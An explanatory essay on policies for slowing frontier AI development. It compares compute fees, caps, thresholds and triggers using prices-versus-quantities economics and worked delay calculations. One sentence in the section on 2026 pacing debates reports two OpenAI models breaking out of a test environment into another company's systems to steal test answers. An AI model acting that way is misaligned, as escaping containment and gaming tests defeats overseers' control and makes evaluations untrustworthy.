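# Gradual versus threshold-triggered policies for slowing frontier AI development

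## What slowing frontier AI means, and the shapes a rule can take

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. A few companies build them, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI. The computing power used to build them has grown several-fold every year. A government that wants more time to prepare for such models can slow their development gradually, for example with a fee on computing power or a limit that moves along a published schedule. It can also act all at once, with a ban on some type of development or a restriction that takes effect when a model crosses a set threshold.

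People in the field now mostly speak of "pacing", which means deliberately slowing the arrival of more capable AI without necessarily stopping it, but their definitions differ. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, defines pacing as moderating when developers in a jurisdiction build AIs above a specified level of capability. For Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pacing means that companies take adequate time to align their models (make them behave as intended) and safeguard them, while outside evaluators confirm that they have done so. A developer that did its safety work very quickly could meet Amodei's definition without any delay, but it would not be pacing by the AI Futures Project's definition.

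### How developers make a frontier model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, describes AI development in stages. Developers first collect and clean a very large body of text, images and other data. In pre-training, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, which are the strengths of its internal connections, over billions or trillions of examples. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model, for instance by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones. Pre-training and post-training together make up the training run. Running the finished model, for customers or inside the company, is called inference. Most past gains came from larger training runs, but since early 2025 more of the gains have come from post-training and from letting models compute for longer when they are used.

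The final training run accounts for a small part of what AI developers spend on research compute, which also covers earlier experiments at many scales, generating artificial data and training models that are never released. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024, or about $500 million out of $5 billion. Their estimates for two much smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, were 12.3% and 22.6%. The estimates cover only three companies and have wide error bars. The final run's share of the actual computation is probably larger than its share of spending, because chips sit idle more often during experiments.

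Inference also uses a large share of compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used roughly half of its 2025 compute for research and half for inference. If the 2024 share for final training runs still held, those runs used about a twentieth of the company's compute, so a rule that applies only to them would leave most of its computing unaffected.

The line between research and inference is also getting harder to draw. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark reported that the company's model Claude had written more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged that May. Inference of that kind is part of building the next model. Taken far enough, it becomes recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable AI models in a loop.

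### Why regulators reach for compute

Data, algorithms and finished models are files that are easy to copy, whereas chips are physical objects. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons why this makes compute a good point of intervention. Compute is detectable, because large-scale development takes thousands of chips in data centres that draw a great deal of power. It is also excludable, because a supplier can withhold chips, and it is countable. Finally, a small number of firms dominate several key steps in its production, such as chip design, fabrication and the making of lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Cloud companies are a further checkpoint, because OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch AI, own very little of their hardware and rent it from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google.

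Training runs are usually measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Denain and Wu assume that pre-training achieves 15% to 35% of a chip's theoretical peak of about 10^15 operations per second. On that assumption, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes 80 to 190 million chip-hours, or about five to eleven weeks on 100,000 chips. A limit in chip-hours would therefore bind different firms than a limit in FLOP, depending on what share of peak speed each firm gets from its chips.

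Detectability is the most disputed of the four properties. Favaro and Clark write that training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos, and that their inputs are general-purpose. I don't think this directly contradicts Sastry and colleagues, who compare chips with code and data, while Favaro and Clark compare training runs with weapons. A large data centre is hard to hide, but it is much harder to see from outside whether its chips are training a model, running experiments or serving customers at a given time.

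Control over computing power also restrains followers less than leaders. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how developers can cheaply train a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" (distillation), and how spreading work across many sites reduces the need for one large computing centre. Distillation needs a stronger model to copy, so it cannot push the frontier forward by itself, but it shortens the time others need to catch up with a slowed frontier.

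Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026, updated 5 November) estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has also grown fivefold a year since 2020 (90% interval: fourfold to sixfold), doubling every 5.2 months. The worked examples below assume fourfold growth a year, or a doubling every six months. They use the low end of the interval because growth may slow. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5-fold a year. Longer training runs supplied about a third of past growth, and Epoch AI expects that source to run out around 2027, when runs reach about nine months, though developers could make up the difference with more chips.

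### How pacing became a policy question in 2026

Calls to slow AI go back at least to an open letter of 2023. In 2026, AI companies' own staff began asking for the means to do it. On 28 July, employees of the leading companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement that now has 1,386 signatories, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They asked the US government to support international work on the technical methods and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They argued that AI research might soon be largely automated, that society might then need more time, and that no company or country wants to slow down alone.

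The statement's signers did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they did not want a pause (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The statement came shortly after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to a test.

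In September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), citing that incident and the speed-up from AI-assisted research as reasons to slow the growth of capabilities. The essay proposed three steps: evaluators embedded inside companies, coordination among democracies, and then global coordination. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, outlined legislation based on five principles. The last two are a speed limit on recursive self-improvement (in practice a waiting period before a new model helps to build the next) and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". Anthropic had meanwhile delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

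The quickest detailed reply came from people who want to slow AI more than Amodei does. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argued for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible while seeking an international deal. Lifland also objected to the kind of rule that Amodei favours, under which government blocks models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, and preferred caps on the compute that companies use for AI research. So people who agree that AI should slow down already disagree about whether to limit a quantity or wait for evidence before imposing restrictions.

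No binding US law yet limits the pace of frontier development. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill of July 2026, would require risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that vary by the size of the developer, but none of these duties would limit the pace of development, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) describes AI bills waiting in committee before the new Congress convenes in January, and a call by Senator Bernie Sanders to pause advanced AI. The federal government has still held models back without such a law. In the summer of 2026, Nolan reports, Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release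 of one of its models because of officials' concerns.

### The shapes of a rule

Tax economists have useful terms for how a burden grows with the amount being taxed. Suppose a rule sets a fee based on the size of a training run, measured in units of 10^26 FLOP, and any threshold is at ten units. The fees below are invented, and each comes to $20 million for a run of twenty units.

| Rule | 5 units | 9 units | 11 units | 20 units |
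|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional fee: $1m a unit | $5m | $9m | $11m | $20m |
| Kink: free up to 10 units, then $2m for each further unit | 0 | 0 | $2m | $20m |
| Staircase: $5m more at every fifth unit | $5m | $5m | $10m | $20m |
| Notch: $20m for any run of 10 units or more | 0 | 0 | $20m | $20m |
| Ban: no runs of 10 units or more | 0 | 0 | forbidden | forbidden |

A developer planning a run of twenty units owes the same under all four fees, but the savings from a smaller run differ. Cutting a run from eleven units to nine saves $2 million under the proportional fee or the kink, $5 million under the staircase and $20 million under the notch. Cutting from twenty units to fifteen saves $5 million under the proportional fee and nothing under the notch. A notch is a point where the total burden jumps, so crossing it even slightly adds a lump sum. At a kink, the burden on each further unit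 changes but the total does not jump, as when a taxpayer moves into a higher income-tax bracket.

A graded instrument is a rule whose burden rises continuously, or in small steps, with the regulated quantity. The proportional fee and the kink both qualify. The staircase is a row of notches, so it counts as graded only if its steps are small. The ban is a notch of unlimited height. Notches of any size give firms a reason to cluster just below the threshold, which economists call bunching. The lump sum at a notch can also be a non-monetary burden that starts at the threshold, such as a licence application or six months of compulsory testing.

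### Smooth in what?

"Gradual" can describe how a rule's burden varies with compute, how it varies over time, or whether it takes effect on a known date rather than when certain evidence appears. Arguments about gradual and sudden policies often fail to distinguish these meanings.

A government could phase in a cap of 10^27 FLOP per training run by setting the ceiling at 1.6 × 10^27 and lowering it by 10^26 each month for six months. This rule would tighten gradually over time, but it would still impose a sharp compute threshold on any given day, because a run 1% over the ceiling would be illegal while a run 1% under it would face no burden.

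Suppose a fee of $1 million per 10^26 FLOP begins overnight on 1 January. The fee rises smoothly with compute, so developers gain little by making a run slightly smaller. But a developer pays nothing for a run that ends on 31 December and the full fee for the same run if it ends a day later. The notch is now in the timing rather than the amount of compute, and developers have a strong reason to rush to finish runs before the fee begins.

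A trigger is an observed event, such as a test result, that brings a pre-agreed restriction into force. The restriction can be anything from a small proportional fee to a ban. A threshold is a value of some measured quantity at which a rule begins to apply, and it doesn't have to depend on new evidence. A developer knows before starting a training run whether it will pass a compute threshold, and existing laws already use such thresholds. But the developer can't be sure what a test of dangerous capabilities will find until there is a model to test, and by then it has spent much of the money. Triggers therefore need more detailed procedures. Anthropic's Favaro and Clark write that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates.

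### Four tests

Four tests matter when comparing these instruments, and the first is how much each one slows development. Slowing can be measured as delay, meaning how much later a given level of capability arrives. Suppose a rule cuts growth in compute, a rough stand-in for capability, from fourfold to twofold a year. After two years, developers have 4 times the starting compute instead of 16 times. They would otherwise have reached that level after one year, so the delay is one year. By year four it has grown to two years. A single postponement causes a delay that stays the same size.

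Compute is an imperfect proxy, though, and the delay depends on which activity slows. Lifland's group modelled Anthropic's six-week postponement of pre-training, with other research continuing, and projected that this would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks the model slightly understates the effect. The projection depends on one group's assumptions, but it fits the evidence that most research compute goes to work other than final training runs.

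Amodei called the same six weeks "very substantial", because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both judgements can be right, since Lifland was estimating when capabilities arrive and Amodei was describing a company's place in the race. A rule therefore also has to be judged separately on whether it makes rivals, at home or abroad, speed up or slow down.

Gaming means that developers escape a rule's burden without slowing down, for example by splitting a run in two, relabelling research as inference or stopping just short of a threshold. The last test is political survival, since a rule that a legislature repeals after a year does little to slow development. Early signs are mixed. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported a chilly reception for Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic, while Newsweek cites a Quinnipiac poll in which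 91% of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI. General support for guardrails is weak evidence that voters would defend a particular fee or cap once they saw its drawbacks.

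## Prices, quantities and the shape of the harm

A fee on compute sets the price of each extra unit and lets developers choose how much to use, while a cap sets the amount and leaves developers to bear whatever cost results. A government that knew exactly what compute was worth to developers could bring about the same level of use either way, but governments don't know this, and their mistakes do different damage under a fee than under a cap. Economists have studied this problem since the 1970s, mostly for pollution, and much of the current argument about AI fees and caps draws on that work.

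### Weitzman's theorem

The central result comes from Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), which treats the regulated quantity as a good, such as clean air. For AI, the matching good is restraint, meaning compute that developers could have spent on frontier development but didn't. An amount of restraint q costs developers C(q) in lost revenue and later products, and brings society a benefit B(q), the harm avoided. The marginal cost (the cost of one more unit) rises with slope C'' > 0, because developers give up their least valuable computing first. The marginal benefit falls with slope B'' < 0, because the first units of restraint prevent the worst harm. A strongly negative B'' therefore means that the harm from each additional unit of compute rises steeply as developers hold back less.

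The regulator has to announce either a required amount of restraint or a price in advance. For AI, the price is a fee that developers avoid on each unit they forgo. Developers then learn their true marginal cost of restraint, which differs from the regulator's estimate by a shock with mean zero and variance σ².

1. Under a price, developers hold back until one more unit of restraint costs them as much as the fee. A positive shock of size α makes them cut their restraint by α/C''. Under a required quantity, restraint stays where it is.
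2. This flexibility saves money, because developers hold back less when restraint is expensive and more when it is cheap. The average saving is σ²/(2C'').
3. The flexibility also does harm. Society loses more when restraint drops by a unit than it gains when restraint rises by a unit. The average loss is σ²|B''|/(2C''²).
4. The price's advantage is the saving minus the loss, or Δ = (σ²/2C''²)(B'' + C''). A positive Δ favours the price and a negative Δ favours the quantity.

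Suppose C'' = 2 and the shock is +2 or −2 with equal probability, so σ² = 4. Under a price, restraint rises or falls by one unit, which saves developers 1 on average. If B'' = −1, this variation reduces society's average benefit by 0.5, so Δ = σ²/8 = +0.5 and the price is better. If B'' = −6, it reduces the benefit by 3, so Δ = −σ²/2 = −2 and a cap is better. The two are equally good when B'' = −2.

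A steep rise in harm favours a cap, because a fee leaves the outcome uncertain and a small error can do great damage. Weitzman's examples are the amount of pollution that makes a river unfit for swimming and the level of defence that just neutralises an opponent's attack. Weitzman wrote that it isn't worthwhile to "fool around" with prices in such cases.

Uncertainty about the benefits of restraint doesn't appear in the formula because it causes the same loss under both instruments, even if the regulator has little idea how dangerous AI is. The exception is when costs and benefits move together, in which case Δ falls by the covariance of the two shocks divided by C''. Suppose that in the first example (B'' = −1) the marginal benefit is half a unit higher when the cost shock is +2 and half a unit lower when it is −2. The covariance is then 1, which eliminates the price's entire advantage of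 0.5.

In frontier AI, a breakthrough that makes each chip-hour more productive probably raises both what a developer loses by holding back and the danger of going ahead. Under a fixed fee, developers would respond by using more compute.

Weitzman's paper also shows that uncertainty about how strongly firms respond to a price weakens the case for using one. If the standard deviation of that response is as large as its average, the expected harm from loose control doubles, which again brings Δ in the first example down to zero. Regulators setting the first large fee on frontier compute would have hardly any evidence on how developers respond.

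The number of firms also matters. A price works better with many firms whose costs vary independently, because the firms with the lowest costs then do most of the restraining. With five firms, B'' = −6 and fully independent shocks, Δ is +σ²/10, so the price does better than a quota even though harm is steep. If all five have the same shock, Δ is −σ²/2. The price does worse once the correlation between firms' shocks exceeds about one sixth. Frontier developers buy similar chips and use similar methods, so their correlation is probably well above that. These figures compare a price with a separate quota for each firm. Tradable permits would also shift restraint to the firms with the lowest costs, if one firm's compute can stand in for another's.

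A government also has to decide whose harm to count. Weitzman (2019), in *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions*, found that when several governments act strategically and their uncertainties are independent, each should apply the original test to its own costs and benefits. If a country bears a quarter of a worldwide harm with a slope of −6, its own slope is −1.5, and with C'' = 2 it prefers a fee, although a cap would serve the world better.

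### Harms that accumulate

Carbon dioxide does damage through the total stock in the atmosphere, and one year's emissions change that stock only slightly. In *Regulating Stock Externalities Under Uncertainty*, Newell and Pizer (1998) adapted Weitzman's formula to this case by multiplying the slope of marginal benefit by two factors, both of which favour quantities. The first reflects persistence, since an excess tonne does harm for as long as it stays in the air. With their figures for decay, interest and growth, it comes to about 25. The second reflects correlation over time, since costs that are high this year tend to be high next year, so errors under a price accumulate instead of cancelling out.

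Newell and Pizer found that a carbon price does much better than a quantity limit. They started from an excess stock of 170 billion tonnes of carbon and emissions of 5 billion tonnes a year. Changing one year's emissions somewhat barely affects the damage from an additional tonne, so marginal benefit is almost flat over the range the policy can affect. Marginal benefit would have to be some 7,300 times as steep as they estimated for a one-year quantity limit to match a price. Over ten years, they estimated that the expected gains from a price would be nearly five times those from a quantity limit.

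Later work has weakened this conclusion without disputing the slopes. In *Taxes Versus Quantities Reassessed*, Karp and Traeger (2018) looked at lasting shocks to technology. An invention that makes it cheaper to cut emissions today will also reduce emissions for decades, so the future stock will be smaller and a tonne emitted today will do less damage. Marginal cost and marginal damage therefore fall together, which is the correlation that counts against prices in Weitzman's analysis. Inventions also spread slowly, lowering costs only a little at first and much more later. This makes the fall in marginal damage larger relative to the fall in current marginal cost, which strengthens the case for quotas. Karp and Traeger found that, for plausible parameters, quotas can beat taxes even for carbon.

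Some of AI's harms accumulate as carbon does, because published methods and leaked model weights don't go away, but the stock is small compared with the flow. If the compute used for frontier training quadruples every year, all earlier years together come to a third of the current year's total, whereas the stock of carbon equalled 34 years of emissions. One year's overshoot can therefore change the danger a great deal, so the main reason for preferring a carbon price doesn't apply to frontier AI. Karp and Traeger's point still seems relevant, since algorithmic advances also last and spread gradually from one developer to others.

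Newell and Pizer also considered a threshold beyond which damage jumps. If the threshold is distant, it makes little difference to this year's choice between a price and a quantity limit, because decay and discounting shrink the effect of today's errors. They suggested a price in the near term and a quantity limit later, or a quantity limit at once if the threshold is close. If compute grows fourfold each year, it will reach a threshold at 100 times today's level in a little over three years.

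All these results assume that the regulator commits to a price or quantity for some time. Weitzman noted that the choice between the two would stop mattering if regulators could adjust continually and firms responded at once. *Prices versus Quantities with Policy Updating* considers the case between those extremes, comparing prices with permits that firms can carry from one period to another. If regulators revise policy to serve society as they learn more, prices are never better than such permits, but prices can be better if political noise drives part of the revisions.

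### When nobody knows where the danger starts

The case for a cap is clearest when the level of compute that would cause a catastrophe is known. Suppose everyone knows that any training run above 12 units of compute ends in disaster. If a fee is meant to produce runs of 10 units, but demand is equally likely to turn out three units higher or lower, the fee would lead to disaster half the time. A cap at 12 units would prevent disaster if developers obeyed it.

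Suppose the danger point is equally likely to be anywhere between 10 and 20 units. Each extra unit in that range adds 10 percentage points to the chance of disaster. Expected harm therefore rises in a straight line, so B'' is zero and a fee is the better policy under Weitzman's formula.

If the disaster would cause harm L and F(x) is the probability that the danger point lies below x, the expected harm of reaching x is L × F(x). How steeply marginal harm rises depends on how concentrated the regulator's beliefs about the danger point are. If those beliefs follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, the steepest slope of marginal harm is about 0.24L/s², so doubling s cuts that slope to a quarter. Uncertainty about where the danger starts therefore weakens the argument for a cap, even though the disaster is all-or-nothing.

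This result has limits, because the expected harm per unit can be constant and still very high. If the disaster would cost $10 trillion, a 10% chance per unit calls for a fee of $1 trillion a unit, which no developer would pay. The fee would then work as a ban, so the choice of instrument would hardly matter. Weitzman's formula is also an approximation for modest cost shocks, and the shocks may not be modest when the quantity quadruples every year.

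Safe progress also changes the odds of disaster. In the example above, a developer that has safely reached 15 units faces a 20% chance of disaster on the next unit, twice the original chance, because fewer possible locations remain for the danger point. But if there is only a 20% chance that the range contains a danger point, the first unit carries a 2% chance of disaster, and the tenth, after nine safe units, carries about 2.4%. A regulator therefore has much more reason to tighten policy as developers advance if it is confident that danger lies close ahead than if it doubts that there is any danger point.

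### Why a FLOP is not like a tonne of carbon

In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* (2026), Calero applies this reasoning to AI, favouring caps where harm jumps with the controlled quantity and taxes where it grows smoothly. That would mean limiting compute to address misalignment and catastrophic misuse, and using taxes to address unemployment and other broad social harms. Calero also notes that developers' willingness to pay rises as AI improves. A fixed tax therefore slows development less over time, but it also relieves some of the pressure that would build up under a fixed cap.

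The rule is a good starting point, but it doesn't determine which harms are steep. A catastrophe may be sudden, but if nobody knows how much compute would trigger it, its expected harm may still rise smoothly with compute. Calero partly allows for this by arguing that, because it is uncertain where dangerous capabilities will emerge, a limit should slow growth so that tests can catch them as they do. This is an argument for gaining time to test, rather than for stopping short of a known threshold. Social harms may not rise smoothly. If workers can find new jobs after slow automation but not after fast automation, marginal harm rises steeply with the pace of deployment, and Weitzman's test could favour a cap there too.

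The comparison to pollution has a more basic problem. A tonne of carbon does the same harm wherever it comes from, but Calero notes that a FLOP used for frontier research is not interchangeable with one used in a startup. How much this matters depends on the harm. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026), which is about wasteful and polluting AI, lists a tax on each company's FLOPs alongside taxes on data-centre electricity and carbon emissions. FLOPs are a reasonable proxy for waste and pollution because all computation uses power.

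FLOP are a worse proxy for economic disruption. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing tokens (the word fragments that models produce), gives the example of a company that needs half as much computation for the same 1,000 tokens after an efficiency gain. The company's FLOP tax halves, although its output displaces as much economic value as before. Efficiency gains cause a similar problem for catastrophic risk, because a better algorithm reaches the same capability with fewer FLOP.

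Compute and cost thresholds may be poor proxies for risk, but *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that they may be the only workable ones until governments can evaluate AI systems well. Its strongest example is a duty to register large models, where a mistake does little harm. A fee or a hard cap needs a more accurate proxy, because each error imposes an unwarranted burden or leaves a risk unrestrained.

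The first developer to reach a capability may impose most of the risk, because a second company that trains a similar model doesn't push the frontier any further. A uniform fee would charge both about the same. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Li Gan, 2026) distinguishes step hazard, the danger of advancing to a stronger model, from state hazard, the danger of having a model of a given strength in operation. Step hazard depends on how far capability moves, while state hazard builds up month by month. The leader causes nearly all of the step hazard, but followers add to the state hazard, for instance by running similar models with weaker safeguards. How much a follower should pay therefore depends on which hazard is larger, and nobody has measured either.

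Trading permits can allow a larger training run without raising total compute. Suppose five developers each hold permits for 10 units of compute, and one buys enough from the others to hold 30 while they keep 5 each. The total is still 50 units, but the largest possible training run has tripled. Williams's *Prices vs Quantities vs Tradable Quantities* finds that fixed quotas can be more efficient than tradable ones when the regulated goods are not perfect substitutes. When the goods are complements, so that each is worth more alongside the others, tradable quotas are never the most efficient choice. Rival developers' restraint seems to be complementary in this way if the danger depends mainly on the most capable model anywhere, because one company's restraint then achieves little unless the others hold back too.

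### Models of a risky technology

Weitzman's regulator knows what to control and is unsure only about costs and benefits. Several recent models instead cover how fast to proceed with a technology that might be dangerous, when society can learn along the way. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which each sector can keep an old technology or adopt a new one that improves faster. The new one may prove to have harmful uses, an event termed a disaster. Some sectors that have adopted it by then cannot switch back, and the harm is proportional to the technology's quality. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely.

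The best path in this model is gradual. Sectors where little can go wrong adopt first, and adoption speeds up as confidence grows. In an illustration, Acemoglu and Lensman assume a 20% chance that there will ever be a disaster, an average wait of 20 years if there is one, and harm of one to five times a sector's output. Full adoption then takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%. A better technology should spread more slowly because the potential harm grows with its quality and a short delay sacrifices little when the gains grow so fast. In sectors where the potential harm is smaller than the technology's output, a better technology should spread faster.

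Private firms adopt too early because they bear only part of the harm. A tax tailored to each sector can fix this, but it is hard to set. For a sector where the harm would be twice the output and firms would bear half the harm, the formula with the illustration's figures gives an initial tax of about 36% of output at the lower growth rate and 250% at the higher one. A uniform tax can delay adoption but can't change the order in which sectors adopt, which is a problem if firms bear the smallest share of the harm in the sectors where society bears the most. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a temporary ban in the most dangerous sectors can be better than no regulation, and that combining a ban with a tax works better than either alone.

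These results concern the spread of AI through the economy more than the training of stronger models. The model also assumes that society learns at the same speed however widely it uses the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that the case for holding back is weaker if early use teaches people how to use the technology safely.

*Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) models a situation closer to frontier development. A developer chooses how far to push irreversible research, learns privately about the dangers as it goes, and wants to go further than the regulator does. The regulator doesn't know what the developer will learn, so the paper looks for the rule with the best worst-case result. That rule is a fixed up-front fee with no further charge on research, up to a hard limit. The fee doesn't depend on how far the developer goes, so it leaves the developer free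 to stop on bad news. The hard limit covers the case in which no bad news arrives and the developer becomes just optimistic enough to continue when the regulator, with the same information, would stop.

Unlike a hard limit, a tax that rises in proportion to research has no safeguard against the worst case, which can be arbitrarily bad. Koh and Sanguanmoo think this worst case arises naturally when harms are large and sudden, because a developer that has seen no disasters stays optimistic. This is probably the strongest formal argument for a hard limit over a graded fee, but it depends on planning for the worst. A regulator with good information about what developers are likely to learn might do better with another rule. When the regulator learns too, the best limit changes with its beliefs. Their later paper, *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), adds learning by waiting to learning by doing,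 and derives a speed limit that adapts over time and is robust to whatever the firm learns or wants.

Liability is an alternative to all of these advance restrictions. In *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, Joshua Gans finds that rules applied after harm occurs, particularly liability, do better in many scenarios. Such rules would work less well against a catastrophe that left no one able to sue or pay.

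Gan's model is the closest to current proposals. It adopts the AI Futures Project's idea of a ceiling on the risk of catastrophe that each company may create per month, and adds a deadline so that a rival cannot overtake. The regulator faces Weitzman's trade-off because it doesn't know how quickly safety research reduces danger. Fixing the division of compute between research, safety and customers makes the dates of progress predictable but leaves the danger uncertain, whereas a risk ceiling limits the danger without fixing the dates.

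In Gan's scenario, the final model would be about 57 times too dangerous without safety research. At the central estimate of research productivity, reducing the danger enough would take at least 17 of the 30 months before the deadline, even with all compute devoted to safety. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as that estimate, no rule can both meet the deadline and reduce the danger enough. Gan shows that one schedule can do both if productivity is at least 69% of the estimate. The developer spends a year on safety research alone, then repeats its original development path with a smaller share of a larger supply of compute. At 69% productivity, the risk of catastrophe under this schedule is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed.

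Those risk figures come from the AI Futures Project's judgements, and other forecasts are much lower. Gan reports that the productivity limits stay the same if the assumed risk at full speed is 25%, 10% or 5%, because the ceiling falls with it. The model assumes that the developer complies and represents the rival only as a fixed deadline.

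## Fees proportional to compute

A compute fee is a set amount per chip-hour or FLOP, or a percentage of what the buyer pays for computing. It slows AI development only if developers use less compute because of the higher price. Its effect also depends on which computing the government charges for.

### What the fee covers

A government could charge the fee when someone buys chips, when a developer trains a model or uses compute for research, or when a customer uses a finished model.

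A tax on chip sales would be the easiest to collect, because so few firms make advanced chips. It would also be the least selective, since similar chips are used to train models, answer customers' questions and forecast the weather. Developers could keep using chips they already owned without paying the tax, but if the computing power of chips sold keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, those chips would supply only about a sixth of total computing power after two years.

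A fee on training runs is much narrower. The blogger Zvi preferred it to taxes on use in *Notes on Potential Future AI Tax Policy*, written when GPT-4 was new. He thought the greatest danger lay in training ever larger models, and that large runs were easier to find. As a last resort, officials could check whether the developer of any model in use had paid. But final training runs were only about a tenth of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024, so doubling their price would have added about 10% to that bill. A developer could absorb the increase, or shift spending from the final run to experiments.

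A fee on all research compute would close this gap, but it would require telling research apart from serving customers on the same chips. According to *Position*, cloud companies already record how much computing each client uses and whether the work is pre-training or inference. Those records would leave hard cases, such as a developer that runs inference for research by having one model write training data for the next.

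Taxing every purchase of data-centre computing would avoid that sorting. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of possible AI taxes, note that such a tax would reach both training and inference. The developer would owe the tax, and the cloud company would remit it to the government. But a company that uses its own data centres buys no cloud computing, so the government would have to charge for internal use as well. Faivre and Cen think that charge makes sense only as a fixed amount per unit of computing.

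Token taxes instead apply to customers' use of a model, usually as a percentage of what they pay for its output. *Position* proposes that cloud companies use their own records to check the token counts that AI companies report. If a cloud company could not verify a count, it would charge an average rate for that type of model. It would demand inside access to the model only as a last resort. These checks would not cover businesses that run open models on their own hardware.

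A token tax mostly slows the use of AI. Faivre and Cen point out that it misses the training and development that produce new models. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, would also exempt sales to businesses, so that the tax doesn't build up along the supply chain. An AI company's own use of its models to write code would go untaxed too, because it isn't a sale. The tax could temporarily free compute for research. If a developer splits its compute evenly between research and customers, as OpenAI roughly did in 2025, and the tax cuts customers' use by a fifth, moving the idle chips to research would give it 20% more compute. Lower sales would also leave less money for later models, but more slowly and less directly. Zvi warned that a flat charge per request would be worse, because companies would train the most powerful model they could to make each request worth the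 charge.

All these taxes need a workable unit. Senator Mark Kelly's Make AI Work for Americans Act would tax "computational processing" in units of 10 kilobytes of data (Leahey 2026), but a computer can do very different amounts of work on the same data. The tax also needs a definition of AI. In *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, Albrecht (2026) asked whether it would cover a graphics chip rendering a video game. He expects a narrow definition to let firms relabel their computing and a broad one to tax everything with a processor. Faivre and Cen suggest taxing all the data-centre activity of any firm that advertises AI. That would work well for OpenAI or Anthropic, but it would also tax Google's email and search.

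### How much delay a fee buys

Suppose the compute that developers want grows by a factor G each year, from Q today to QG^t after t years. If the price elasticity of demand is ε, a 1% higher price leads them to use about ε% less. A constant tax rate τ multiplies the price by 1 + τ, so they use QG^t(1 + τ)^−ε instead.

The tax therefore divides compute by the same factor every year, and growth continues at its old pace. Developers reach any given level of compute later, by as long as it takes growth to make up that factor:

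delay = ε · ln(1 + τ) / ln G years

With ε = 1 and fourfold annual growth, a 100% tax halves compute. Developers need six months to double it again, so they run six months late, and the delay is still six months ten years later. A 10% tax delays them by 25 days and a 2% tax by five days. Because of the logarithm, each additional percentage point of tax adds less delay. A 300% tax delays them by a year and a 700% tax by 18 months.

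The fee rate has to keep rising to slow growth rather than postpone it once. If ε = 1, cutting growth from fourfold to twofold a year requires the taxed price to double every year relative to the untaxed price. The rate is then 100%, 300% and 700% in the first three years, and 3,100% in the fifth. If ε is only 0.5, the taxed price must quadruple every year, and the first three rates are 300%, 1,500% and 6,300%.

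A fixed dollar fee per FLOP does a little of this automatically, because computing gets cheaper. If the price of a FLOP fell by a third each year, a fee equal to 100% of the price in the first year would equal 150% in the second and 225% in the third. With ε = 1, growth would drop from fourfold to a little over threefold a year.

Better algorithms weaken every version of the fee. If they made each FLOP three times as effective every year, effective compute would grow twelvefold a year instead of fourfold, and the 100% tax would delay that growth by a little over three months. The fee also gives developers a stronger reason to look for more efficient algorithms.

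### How strongly developers would respond

There is very little evidence on ε for frontier developers. *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* (2026), an energy-modelling paper, assumes that the elasticity of demand for AI computing is between 0.2 and 0.7, because electricity and compute are a small part of the value of AI services. This range covers everyone who uses AI. Frontier developers could respond more strongly to price, because compute is a much larger part of their costs. The table shows the effect of a constant 100% tax if compute would grow fourfold a year without the tax.

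| Elasticity ε | Compute still used | Delay | Revenue, as a share of untaxed spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 87% | 5 weeks | 87% |
| 0.7 | 62% | 4 months | 62% |
| 1 | 50% | 6 months | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 1 year | 25% |

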